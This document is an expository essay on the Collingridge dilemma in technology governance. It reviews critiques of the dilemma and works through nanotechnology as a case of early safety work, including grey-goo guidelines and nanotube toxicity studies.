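# When to make a new technology safe: early ignorance and late lock-in

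## What the Collingridge dilemma says and how to judge success

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. When a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know the harms, control is costly and slow. David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is now a standard reference point in technology assessment, a field in which researchers try to work out the effects of new technologies in time for policymakers to act.

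Collingridge's book words the dilemma in two slightly different ways. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote page 19, where he wrote that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant controlling it, and that by the time those consequences are apparent "control has become costly and slow". Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing* (2010), quotes a blunter passage from earlier in the book: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The page 19 version is easier to defend because it can be true even if people have some inkling of a harm, provided they know too little to justify acting. How much knowledge is enough to act on is a matter of judgement, and much of the disagreement about early precautions is about where to set that threshold.

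Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that would one day run out. These effects are now well known, but the car is hard to change. The easy period was short, with US motor vehicle registrations rising from about 8,000 in 1900 to almost 500,000 by 1910.

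### The information problem and the power problem

Collingridge began from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harms only if someone knows about those harms, present or future, and there is a way to change the technology that prevents them. People could change the car in 1908 but did not know why they should, and now that they know, they struggle to change it. Writers on the subject call the early lack of knowledge the information problem and the later difficulty of making changes the power problem.

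As a technology spreads, people tend to learn more about its harms, but the technology also tends to become harder to change. The dilemma arises when change becomes impractical before the evidence of harm is convincing. If the evidence comes first, there is a period in which control is both justified and practical. Critics dispute whether change becomes impractical first as often as Collingridge supposed.

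The information problem is worst under ignorance, when people don't know which outcomes are possible. It is milder when they know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. The usual way to weigh a risky choice is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which requires a list of possible outcomes. A carmaker in 1908 could have listed crashes, fires and frightened horses, guessed their probabilities and improved the guesses with experience. Smog made from exhaust gases would not have been on the list, and better estimates of the other risks would not have revealed it. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, contrasts such ignorance with the situation in medicine, where researchers usually know the possible effects of a treatment even when they cannot put reliable probabilities on them.

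Croy points out that Collingridge also used the word more loosely, for any case in which people cannot predict consequences well enough to warrant control. That includes cases where experts have named a harm but disagree about how likely it is. The difference matters because research can help estimate the likelihood of a named harm, but nobody can direct research at a harm that nobody has thought of.

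The power problem comes from entrenchment, which means that a technology has become expensive and slow to change for technical, economic or political reasons. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) lists what builds up around a technology: investments, infrastructure, institutional commitments, routines and users' habits. For the car, this includes refineries, road budgets, suburbs without trains, and people who chose their jobs and houses expecting to drive. Changing one part means changing many others. Lock-in is the kind of entrenchment that comes from self-reinforcing adoption, where each new user makes the leading option more attractive to the next. Entrenchment is also more than a shortage of information, as Genus and Stirling stress, because people can understand a harm and still lack the means to make anybody change.

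So better foresight alone can deal with only half of the difficulty. Yet according to van de Poel, most approaches of recent decades have tried to anticipate consequences better, so that designers can avoid harms from the start. Collingridge thought accurate prediction was hopeless that early and preferred decisions that people can easily correct. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, repeats a common complaint among Collingridge's readers that people remember the dilemma far better than the search for ways to govern despite it.

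### Two meanings of "early"

The form of a technology is the design, materials and main uses it settles into. Early safety work is research, rules or restraint begun before anyone knows that form, or before the technology is in wide use. Late safety work is research, rules or redesign begun after the technology is entrenched.

The "or" in the definition of early safety work joins two different situations. Around 1900, steam, electric and petrol cars were all on sale, and an engineer worried about safety could not have known which kind to study, even though people already expected cars to be widely used. Flink, in *Car Culture*, quotes the principal examiner at the US Patent Office, who in 1901 described confidence in the automobile's future as an impression "as common as it is usually vague".

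An electric car in 1990 was in the opposite position. Few people drove one, but its form was largely familiar, and Croy remarks that its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. With leaded petrol, cars were already common in the United States when a federal commission endorsed the fuel in 1925, as Sutton recounts in a history for *Chemistry World*. A rule on fuel additives that year would have come early in the use of lead, even though it was late in the spread of the car. Collingridge's example is also imprecise, since nobody in 1908 foresaw lead in petrol partly because nobody had yet decided to add it.

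"Wide use" also needs some care. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when there is only limited operational experience with it, and observes that whether it counts as experimental can depend on the harm in question. Engineers have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, long enough to learn a lot about reactors but very little about waste that has to stay safely in storage for up to 10,000 years. It is usually more informative to ask whether safety work came early for a particular harm than for the technology as a whole.

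What a safety researcher can do early on depends heavily on whether the technology's form is known. If it is known and few people use the technology, the researcher can test the technology itself on a small scale. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which were still confined to specific cities long after people had begun to argue about how they should behave in unavoidable crashes. If the form is unknown, the researcher has to guess what to study, and even excellent work may be useless if the guess is wrong.

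There is also a period between early and late safety work when a technology is widely used but still easy to change. If this period lasts long enough for the harms to show, ordinary regulation can deal with them.

### Why hindsight misjudges precaution

Suppose a household pays £300 a year to insure a £250,000 house against fire, and the chance of losing the house in any year is one in a thousand. The expected loss is £250 a year, so the policy costs £50 a year more than it pays back on average. Most owners would still buy it, because losing the house would ruin them. After twenty years without a fire they have paid £6,000, but few people would call the policy a mistake. The chance of having no fire in that time was about 98 per cent from the start, so the lack of one is almost no evidence of whether it was wise to insure.

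It can be reasonable to prepare for a danger without believing it is likely, as long as its probability and severity together justify the effort. People often forget this when they judge safety work, so those who warned of a disaster look like alarmists if it doesn't happen.

Hindsight can also make precautions look more successful than they were. A safeguard that works prevents the disaster that would have shown it was needed, so its record looks the same as that of a useless safeguard against an imaginary danger. Defenders of the useless safeguard can then take credit for preventing a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

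The comparison with insurance does not justify every precaution, either. At £20,000 a year, the same policy would have been foolish whether or not there was a fire. Insurers can also use long records of fires to set a price, but a new technology has no such record. Much of the argument over early safety work is about how much precaution the risk justified.

### Five tests

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines the 1975 meeting at which biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. Grace wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on risks from AI. The report divides the question of whether the meeting succeeded into several smaller ones, five of which can be applied to any precaution.

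1. Was the prediction correct? This is the easiest test to apply and the easiest to misuse. If somebody gives a disaster a 5 per cent chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been a good one. Grace allows for this, while adding that people who put the risk lower still made the better prediction.

2. Was the prediction reasonable on the evidence then available? A forecast can be reasonable and wrong, or right by luck. Asking present-day experts helps less than one might hope. Grace argues that what science has gained in the meantime is almost entirely discoveries, not better general reasoning, so today's scientists have no special authority on what their predecessors should have concluded.

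3. Was the plan good in expectation? In the simplest version, a plan passes if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm it would do, *r* is the share of that harm the plan would remove, and *C* is the cost of the plan, including any benefits it delays. Take a 1 per cent chance of a £10 billion harm and a plan that would remove half of it. Anything under £50 million is then worth paying, and somewhat more if the harm would be ruinous, as with the house. Under ignorance nobody can fill in *p* or *H* with any confidence. The cost of the plan, and the ease of undoing it, then have to carry more of the argument.

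4. Did the plan help? This requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Grace separates a plan's immediate aims, such as getting researchers to observe a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt), from its ultimate aim of averting harm, and also counts side effects, good and bad. Asilomar largely achieved the former, in Grace's judgement, against dangers that turned out to be close to non-existent.

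5. Would the plan have helped had the danger been real? Grace imagines organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism gives people a brief stomach ache, the procedures have halved the problem. If it would destroy civilisation, they have bought the world about a month. So a safeguard that is perfectly adequate against a harm that recurs can be nearly worthless against one that needs to happen only once.

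The household's fire policy never paid out, but it still does well on this list. It was reasonable to think a fire possible, the price was fair, and the insurer would have paid. Early safety work will often turn out not to be needed either. It is fairest to judge it mainly on whether the forecast was reasonable, whether the plan was worth the money and effort, and whether it would have worked.

Late safety work is easier to assess because the harm is usually plain by then. The main remaining questions are whether the remedy worked, what it cost, and how much damage people suffered before it came. Comparing results alone unfairly favors late work, which can target dangers that have already proved real, while early work also has to cover dangers that may never appear.

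### The technologies

The cases that follow differ in how much people knew when safety work began and in how hard the technology was to change by then.

- Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of millionths of a millimetre, and the argument about its safety began before anybody knew what its main products would be.
- Internet protocols are the shared rules by which computers exchange data, and they are hard to change because a computer gains little from new rules that the others do not follow.
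- Leaded petrol, CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and unencrypted web traffic were all in wide use before the main efforts to replace them.
- Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, and biologists had to decide how to handle it when the technique was only a few years old.
- Engineered crops and engineered embryos carry deliberate genetic changes, which can spread through fields in the one case and pass to future children in the other.
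- Nuclear secrecy, quantum-safe encryption (codes meant to withstand future quantum computers) and limits on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules) are all attempts to prepare for a danger before it exists.
- Artificial intelligence raises the question of timing both for research and for regulation, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma is sharper here, because continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors may reveal the harms only after serious damage.

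## The dilemma's premises and the objections to them

Collingridge called his problem a dilemma but never set it out as a formal argument. Croy does so in two versions, one of which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who tries to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react to them as they appear.
2. Early prediction fails because the predictions are unreliable.
3. Reacting fails because by then the technology is too rigid to change.
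4. Therefore the attempt fails, through either bad prediction or rigidity.

Logicians call this pattern a constructive dilemma: A or B; if A then C; if B then D; therefore C or D. It is valid, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to find a false premise.

Croy's wording is stronger than Collingridge's, though. Collingridge wrote that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", so he allowed that people sometimes manage it. If we replace "fails" with "is difficult" throughout, the argument is still valid, but it shows only that control is difficult. One clear success would refute Croy's version, but even many successes might not refute the weaker one.

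Croy objects to the first premise, arguing that many technologies, perhaps most, are in a middle state where people can predict some of the consequences fairly reliably and the knowledge has not come too late. How much they can predict therefore has to be judged case by case. People can also combine the two approaches in the premise by making early choices that make it easier to react later. Collingridge himself hoped to escape the dilemma this way.

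Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions in the argument, about time, knowledge, and who has the power to act, and they doubt all three.

### Time

Collingridge assumed that a technology passes from an early stage to a late one. Liebert and Schmidt connect this assumption to the linear model of innovation, in which science leads to a technology, which then goes to market. They object that real innovation is full of accidents and feedback, and that the model leaves out the people, institutions and politics involved. They also say that Collingridge never clearly defines "early" and "late".

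If they are right, one part of a technology can be rigid while another is still flexible. A carmaker can change the exhaust system in next year's model but cannot shorten the distance between suburbs and shops. There would then be no single date after which the car was beyond control, and reacting late might work for one of its harms but fail for another.

Millstone (2022), however, argues in *Technology Assessment Policies* that the circular models that replaced the linear model give policymakers even less guidance, because they suggest that "you cannot change anything without changing everything" and offer no obvious place to start. Millstone proposes a revised linear model instead. The dilemma probably requires only a rough sequence, since investments and habits build up over time even if innovation moves in loops.

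Liebert and Schmidt themselves later gave a reason to worry more about timing. In *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic* (2018), they argue that basic research and technology development have merged so far that problems built in at the start take effect sooner, and that later attempts at correction hardly ever succeed. They give no measurements to support this diagnosis. If it is correct, the middle period Croy relies on is getting shorter.

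### Knowledge

Collingridge wrote that the future development of a technology "cannot be foreseen in any detail". Liebert and Schmidt reply that he was thinking only of factual predictions about consequences, and that people can also examine from the start what a technology's developers intend and what the underlying science makes possible. Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, adds that many new technologies build on older ones or combine them, so assessors can identify many of the risks very early. For instance, somebody assessing a new type of nuclear reactor already knows a good deal about radioactive waste.

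Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that early on, a technology's likely consequences may be known only to the people working closely on it. In that case, a regulator needs disclosure from those people more than it needs new research.

The most detailed reply comes from Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), he argues that the dilemma wrongly presumes that people who understand a technology poorly must also understand its harms poorly. A new machine can cause a familiar kind of harm. If it burns fuel, engineers can estimate its emissions before anyone has sold one, and scientists already know what most of those emissions do to lungs. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," Parson writes. By his account, most of the major successes in managing environmental, health and safety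 risks over the preceding forty years involved harms of this kind.

Harm is harder to predict when its mechanism is new to science. Cars were already in large-scale use when Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s how their exhaust produced the smog over Los Angeles. Scientists also discovered the mechanisms behind acid rain and the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer only after the products responsible were in large-scale use. In the 1990s Theo Colborn and colleagues found that some of the chemicals Rachel Carson had warned about thirty years earlier could also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations. People had missed this effect despite using the chemicals for decades and knowing another way they did harm.

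Parson concludes that a newly identified mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. This fits the car, whose makers in 1908 could have foreseen crashes but not smog. But Parson relies on selected famous cases and doesn't count the new mechanisms that caused little trouble. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because nobody can foresee harm through a mechanism that hasn't been discovered. A regulator can at least check the known mechanisms first, which by Parson's account would catch a lot of harms.

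People can know how a technology causes harm without knowing how large the harm will be. Liebert and Schmidt (2018) observe that a single car would be no problem, and that many of the car's harms came from its success. Somebody in 1908 would have needed to predict how many cars would be sold, as well as the chemistry, to foresee those harms.

### Power

Liebert and Schmidt notice that Collingridge is often vague about who should control a technology, and that he sometimes slips into the passive voice. They think he assumes that politicians stand outside a technology and adjust it by law, as an engineer adjusts a machine tool. They would also count people inside the technology's development among those who control it. In Schmidt's later work, these include scientists, engineers, university leaders and managers of research programmes, who can change a project long before any law covers it.

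Another objection is that early control is often difficult even when somebody knows what to do, whereas Collingridge's wording suggests that it is fairly easy. There may be no agency in charge, since regulators usually presume that research and new products may go ahead unless there is a strong and established reason to stop them. A law also has to define what it covers, which is difficult if the technology has no clear boundaries. Parson mentions clumsy attempts by legislators to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists easily avoided as their methods advanced. And there may be many people to control. When Parson was writing, hobbyists could buy gene-editing kits for about $200.

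Competition makes early control even harder. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge listed competition, whether between firms or countries, among the obstacles. Rivals can become so absorbed in improving one version of a technology that they stop considering alternatives. A developer who sees a danger may also hesitate to slow down alone.

None of this resolves the dilemma. Croy's argument does not require early control to be easy. If early control is hard, the situation is worse than Collingridge described, because foresight alone would not be enough. Someone who had predicted smog perfectly in 1908 would still have had to persuade the competing carmakers to act.

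There is better evidence against the claim that late control fails. Parson grants that regulation usually lags behind: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first". Those who want controls often lose the first round or two, but their chances then improve because the harms become harder to dismiss as the activity grows, and engineers meanwhile find cheaper ways to reduce them. Collingridge emphasised that growth makes a technology harder to change, but Parson argues that it also strengthens the case for changing it.

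Coal is a useful test because few technologies are more entrenched. According to the estimates Parson cites, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after regulators had tightened the rules. Regulators achieved this 44 per cent fall without getting rid of coal, and for many harms a retrofit (a safety feature added to a technology already in wide use) is enough. Still, the 13,200 deaths in 2010 give some idea of how much harm can remain when control comes late. Parson adds that late control works only if the environment can tolerate the delay, so it does not help against a sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

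Late control can also fail when lack of knowledge is not the main problem. Parson describes work by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is sustainable. Political pressure pushes officials to resolve the doubt in favour of a larger catch, so the interests that make control difficult also influence what people accept as known. Scientists had understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and two or three decades before governments took up the issue, they had confirmed that it could matter. Parson blames most of the later "controversy" on people with material or ideological reasons to oppose controls, so earlier discovery would not obviously have helped.

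### Six types of risk

Parson compares risks by how well people understand the danger and how able they are to act on it. Three types of risk have gone comparatively well and three badly.

| Type of risk | Example | Knowledge conditions | Control conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed well** | | | |
| Familiar mechanism, even if the technology is new | Air pollutants from combustion | Good: scientists can measure the emissions and know their effects | Fair: known legal tools apply, though industry may resist |
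| Precaution built into a complex system | Civil aviation | Weak: serious failures are rare and have complicated causes | Strong: competent operators, layered safeguards and broad agreement on strict control |
| Possible catastrophe from research | Particle colliders | Very weak: experts disagree on whether the danger is even possible | Very strong: few laboratories, which depend on public funding |
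| **Managed badly** | | | |
| Newly identified mechanism | Hormone-disrupting chemicals | Weak at first: scientists dispute the new claim | Weak: the products are in wide use and regulators may need new powers |
| Harm that depends on social and political responses | Smartphones and driving safety | Weak: much depends on how people behave | Weak: there are many users to police, and limits may restrict their freedom |
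| Weakly defined technology | Synthetic biology | Very weak: one name covers many different activities | Very weak: rules may miss the real risks or be easy to evade |

In each of the well-managed types, at least one of the two conditions is favourable. Engineers can't calculate every way an airliner might crash, but they can still add layers of protection because everybody agrees that crashes are terrible and the industry uses standardised designs. Recombinant DNA belongs with the colliders because it was also research that funders and a small scientific community could restrain.

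With the badly managed types, people have little knowledge or control, sometimes for the same reason. If the harm from smartphones depends on what millions of drivers do with them, it is hard to predict and to prevent. The simplest version of the dilemma, in which people lose control as they gain knowledge, does not account for cases where they lack both and may gain neither by waiting.

Parson offers the six types as a loose classification. They overlap and leave some risks out, and what counts as "well managed" is partly a matter of judgement. Parson counts nuclear power, for example, as a success alongside aviation, because the radiation from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima will probably kill almost no members of the public. Chernobyl was much worse, with about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 later deaths from cancer, but American coal pollution was killing more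 people than that each year.

In their 2018 paper, Liebert and Schmidt take nearly the opposite view. They see no hope of reshaping nuclear technology, because its problems are deep-rooted and attempts to ease them create new ones. Uranium enrichment, for instance, can supply either a reactor or a bomb. Much of this disagreement is about which harms to count. Parson's favourable verdict is mainly about accidents, and Parson names waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons as the most serious unresolved risks.

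A record without catastrophes may also be luck. Suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through forty years without one is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent. Forty years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers can partly overcome this problem by learning from many smaller failures how a large one might begin.

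The colliders have no such record of smaller failures, and if one had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be alive to record it. Parson accepts that the risk assessments in such cases may have been more a ritual than a sound basis for going ahead, which would mean that people took a dangerous step and happened to avoid disaster.

### Does the dilemma separate technology from society?

Other critics reject an assumption behind Collingridge's premises, that technology and society are separate. Kiran (2012), in *Responsible design*, calls this an "externalist framework" and proposes one in which technology and society define each other. In a second 2012 paper, *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, Kiran uses the example of Dutch telecare, which supports patients in their own homes. Kiran argues that designers who ignore how a technology acquires its meaning and function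 in practice may produce a counterproductive design.

Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's 1985 reply to an earlier version of this complaint, in which he wrote that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". They find the reply somewhat defensive, but it has some force. Collingridge explained entrenchment mainly by the way technologies come to depend on one another, but he also counted two social factors, competition and the dogmatism of experts, among the obstacles to control.

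If Kiran is right, the dilemma's knowledge problem is worse, because some facts about a technology's function do not exist until people use it, which makes early prediction even harder. But the control problem is somewhat milder, because users can keep changing what a technology does after its design is finished, as patients and nurses can with a telecare system.

Nordmann objects more fundamentally that people should not treat the dilemma as a problem to solve at all. To find the "right moment" for control, they would need to know about remote outcomes while those outcomes were still open, and Nordmann thinks nobody can have such mastery of the future. Societies can instead try something, watch what happens and adjust. This is good advice, and close to what Collingridge recommended, but it assumes that people can still adjust once they have seen the results, which entrenchment puts in doubt.

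### The pacing problem

People often mention the Collingridge dilemma together with the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. Opponents of precautionary regulation sometimes treat the two as nearly the same. They say the dilemma puts more emphasis on the problem's social causes and implies a remedy, which is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are young.

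The two problems overlap because when a technology spreads quickly, legislators have less time between learning of a harm and finding the technology hard to change. But the pacing problem is about speed, while the dilemma is about whether people learn of a harm while they can still practically act on it. In 1908, a parliament that could pass any law overnight would have had no pacing problem, but it still would not have known about smog.

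The dilemma can also arise when a technology hardly changes. Imagine a wood preservative that makes people ill after thirty years of exposure. Its recipe stays the same, so the law does not become outdated. But by the time doctors notice the illness, builders have put the preservative in a million houses.

Collingridge preferred correctable decisions to early prediction, so the remedy his dilemma implies is not his own. Others have used the dilemma to argue for strict early rules, but they must also argue that such rules are worth having when nobody knows much about the harm.

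### What survives

Parson calls the extreme claim that adequate control is impossible "clearly refuted by historical experience". Combustion and coal are enough to show this, even if some of the other successes were luck. Knowledge still tends to come late and control tends to become more expensive, but this tendency is much stronger for some technologies than for others. It is weak where a familiar pollutant comes from equipment that engineers can modify. Collingridge's original pessimism may be about right where the mechanism is unknown and the damage is irreversible.

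Parson expects the difficult cases to become more common. Human activity is putting more pressure on global systems that scientists do not fully understand, so more harms may come through unfamiliar mechanisms. Fields such as synthetic biology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence are also producing very general capabilities, whose risks depend heavily on how people choose to use them.

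## What can be known before a technology has a form: nanotechnology

A roulette player faces risk, because the wheel has 37 pockets and anyone can work out the chance of each result. People who live beside a volcano face uncertainty, because they know it might erupt but usually have too little evidence to say how likely that is in a given year. The engineers who put CFCs into refrigerators in the 1930s faced ignorance. They knew that the gases didn't burn and weren't very poisonous, but nobody considered that they might damage the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the chemistry in the 1970s.

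Anyone trying to make a technology safe before it exists may also face ignorance of form, meaning they don't know what the technology will be. Suppose an official in 1880 had to prevent deaths from flying machines. The official would need to study hydrogen fires if the machines turned out to be airships, or how wings lose lift if they turned out to be aeroplanes. Either danger is fairly easy to investigate once the design is settled, but ten years of excellent work on hydrogen would do little for people in aeroplanes.

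When planners don't know what form a technology will take, the test of whether a plan is good in expectation must include the chance that they have guessed the right one. The plan is worth its cost if *f* × *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *f* is that chance and *p* is the probability that the danger is real if they have guessed right. In the earlier example, a plan against a possible £10 billion harm was worth up to £50 million. If the planners have a one in five chance of having guessed the form, the plan is worth only up to £10 million, or somewhat more if some of the work would carry over to other forms.

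Nanotechnology is a good test because two groups began safety work on it early and made different guesses about the form it would take. One prepared for machines that copy themselves, and the other for manufactured particles.

### Self-replicating machines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything by putting molecules together, including more assemblers. In one of the book's examples, every machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so a single machine becomes about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings.

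If such machines could feed on ordinary matter outdoors, people might be unable to stop any that escaped. People called the extreme version "grey goo". The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) describes it as the Earth turned into "an indistinct mass of swarming nanobots". In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should not develop the technology at all. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined him in calling for a moratorium.

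The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, preferred rules. Drexler and eleven others discussed them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Their precedent was the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which they took as proof that people can prepare in advance. Under the version of June 2000, developers would have had to do the following:

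- Never build a replicator that can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Build in safety mechanisms. A machine might depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, so that it would stop working if it escaped.
- Encrypt any blueprint that a machine carries, so that a single copying error would scramble the whole thing. Mutations could then never build up, and the machines could not evolve.
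- Keep audit trails of replication.
- Share the manufacturing technology, where possible, only with people who had agreed to the guidelines. Anybody could have the finished products if these met the guidelines.

The group hoped that organisations paying for the research would adopt the rules voluntarily, perhaps in return for cheaper insurance. It declined to endorse a treaty, partly because a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. This worry is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to voluntary guidelines.

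Many chemists doubted that there would ever be anything to regulate. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms themselves, and so would be too fat to fit together in the space where a reaction happens. He also argued that they would be too sticky to let go of the atoms they picked up. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already build molecules to order. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, where nobody could make many of the materials Drexler had in mind.

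Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that engineers can make diamond machines that do. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how much such machines could do.

By then Drexler had partly retreated from his warnings about grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory of specialised machines, none of which could copy itself, would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. His case was that nobody needed replicators, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could build them.

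The guidelines changed accordingly. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) distinguished between ordinary nanomaterials, molecular factories and replicators. A machine taken out of one of the proposed factories would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket". Jacobstein also turned the rules into scorecards on which scientists, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein admitted that explicit talk of long-term risks and regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

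Even the people who expected molecular manufacturing had changed their minds about its form within six years, and many of their original design rules now applied to a machine they saw no good reason to build. But the factories Drexler proposed were safer as well as more efficient. If the preference for factories had guided a real industry, it might have done more good than the audit trails.

No such industry appeared, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (National Science and Technology Council, 2026) lists smart bandages, computer hardware, water filters and drug carriers among its examples of nanotechnology.

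### Nanoparticles and the asbestos analogy

Companies had meanwhile begun to sell much simpler products, such as carbon nanotubes, thin hollow fibres of carbon. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, which called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles.

In the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), Anthony Seaton, a doctor who sat on the working group, described how it had reached its conclusions. The physicists could assess grey goo from first principles. Medical hazards were harder to assess, because scientists knew little about how very small particles interact with cells. The group therefore looked for familiar materials that resembled the new ones. It compared nanotubes with asbestos, and rounder nanoparticles with the particles in polluted air.

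The working group wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new substances, even where companies already sold the same chemical in larger pieces. It also wanted full safety assessments before nanoparticles went into consumer products, a dedicated research centre, and, until more was known, a ban on releasing free nanoparticles to clean up groundwater.

Five years later the government had done little of this. Seaton recalled it had set aside almost no new money for research on the hazards. David Santillo of Greenpeace went through all 21 recommendations and answered the one about safety assessments with "IF ONLY!" Andrew Maynard, who had worked on nanotechnology safety for the US government, pointed to a recent paper in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that highlighted 45 sites around the world where people were releasing nanoparticles to clean soil and groundwater.

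The working group also did not fully know what form the technology would take. It knew the products would contain small particles, but Maynard points out that it did not predict how widely companies would use nanoscale silver in consumer goods.

### The mouse experiments

The comparison with asbestos was specific enough to test. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes that line the chest and abdomen. Toxicologists had theorised decades earlier that much of the danger comes from the length of the fibres. Immune cells called macrophages normally swallow foreign particles, but they cannot close around a fibre that is too long. They keep trying, which leads to lasting inflammation. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* puts the critical length at about 15 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

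In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues tested whether nanotubes behave in the same way (described in Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac, *Mesothelioma*, 2009). They injected some mice with 50 micrograms of nanotubes each, into the abdominal cavity, and compared two samples of long nanotubes with a short sample and a tangled one. Other mice received long or short fibres of brown asbestos, or carbon black, a fine powder of the same element as nanotubes. The researchers looked for damage after one day and after seven.

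Only the long nanotubes and long asbestos, not the short and tangled nanotubes, caused inflammation and granulomas, which are small clumps of immune cells. The fibre theory predicted this result, which suggests that a fibre's length matters more than whether it is carbon or asbestos.

A week is too short for cancer to develop, though, and *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* points out that the experiment did not show whether the inflammation would persist and lead to mesothelioma. Other teams looked for tumours directly:

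- Takagi and colleagues found mesotheliomas in mice after injecting 3 milligrams of nanotubes, 60 times Poland's dose. These mice had a genetic defect that makes them prone to cancer. Blue asbestos also gave them tumours.
- Sakamoto and colleagues injected 240 micrograms into each of seven ordinary rats, and six developed mesothelioma within a year. None of the seven rats given about twice as much blue asbestos did.
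- Muller and colleagues found no mesotheliomas two years after injecting rats with 2 to 20 milligrams of very short nanotubes.

Muller's result fits the theory well. *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* gives another reason why some nanotubes appear harmless. The thinnest ones probably curl up and tangle, so they behave more like particles than fibres. Sakamoto's result fits less well, because most of those nanotubes were only 1 to 4 micrometres long, and the asbestos included as the dangerous comparison had no effect in the time available. Length clearly matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

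All of these researchers injected the fibres, so they showed what can happen when nanotubes reach the lining of the body, but not how many would get there if a worker breathed them in. Jaurand and colleagues mention a study in which researchers put nanotubes into rats' lungs and, after six months, found no evidence that any had moved beyond the lungs.

In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of long, stiff nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It judged the evidence on other nanotubes too weak to classify them.

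### Rules and money

European lawmakers went furthest. From 2013 cosmetics companies had to print "nano" beside nanoscale ingredients on the label, and since January 2020 companies that register a chemical in the EU have had to give specific information about its nanoscale forms. These rules go a long way towards what the working group had asked for sixteen years earlier. However, the registration rules start at one tonne a year, and Santillo had warned in 2009 that such thresholds might be meaningless for many nanomaterials, because companies often make them in small amounts.

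American rules require less. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency required companies to report what they knew about the nanoscale chemicals they made, but not to carry out new tests. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches dangers at work, recommended in 2013 that the air workers breathe contain no more than 1 microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre, averaged over a working day. Employers have no legal duty to follow it.

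The US government reports its safety research under "responsible development", a category that also includes work on ethical and social questions. The sums are a small share of federal spending on nanotechnology.

| Year | All nanotechnology | Responsible development | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | $2,248 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2,122 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
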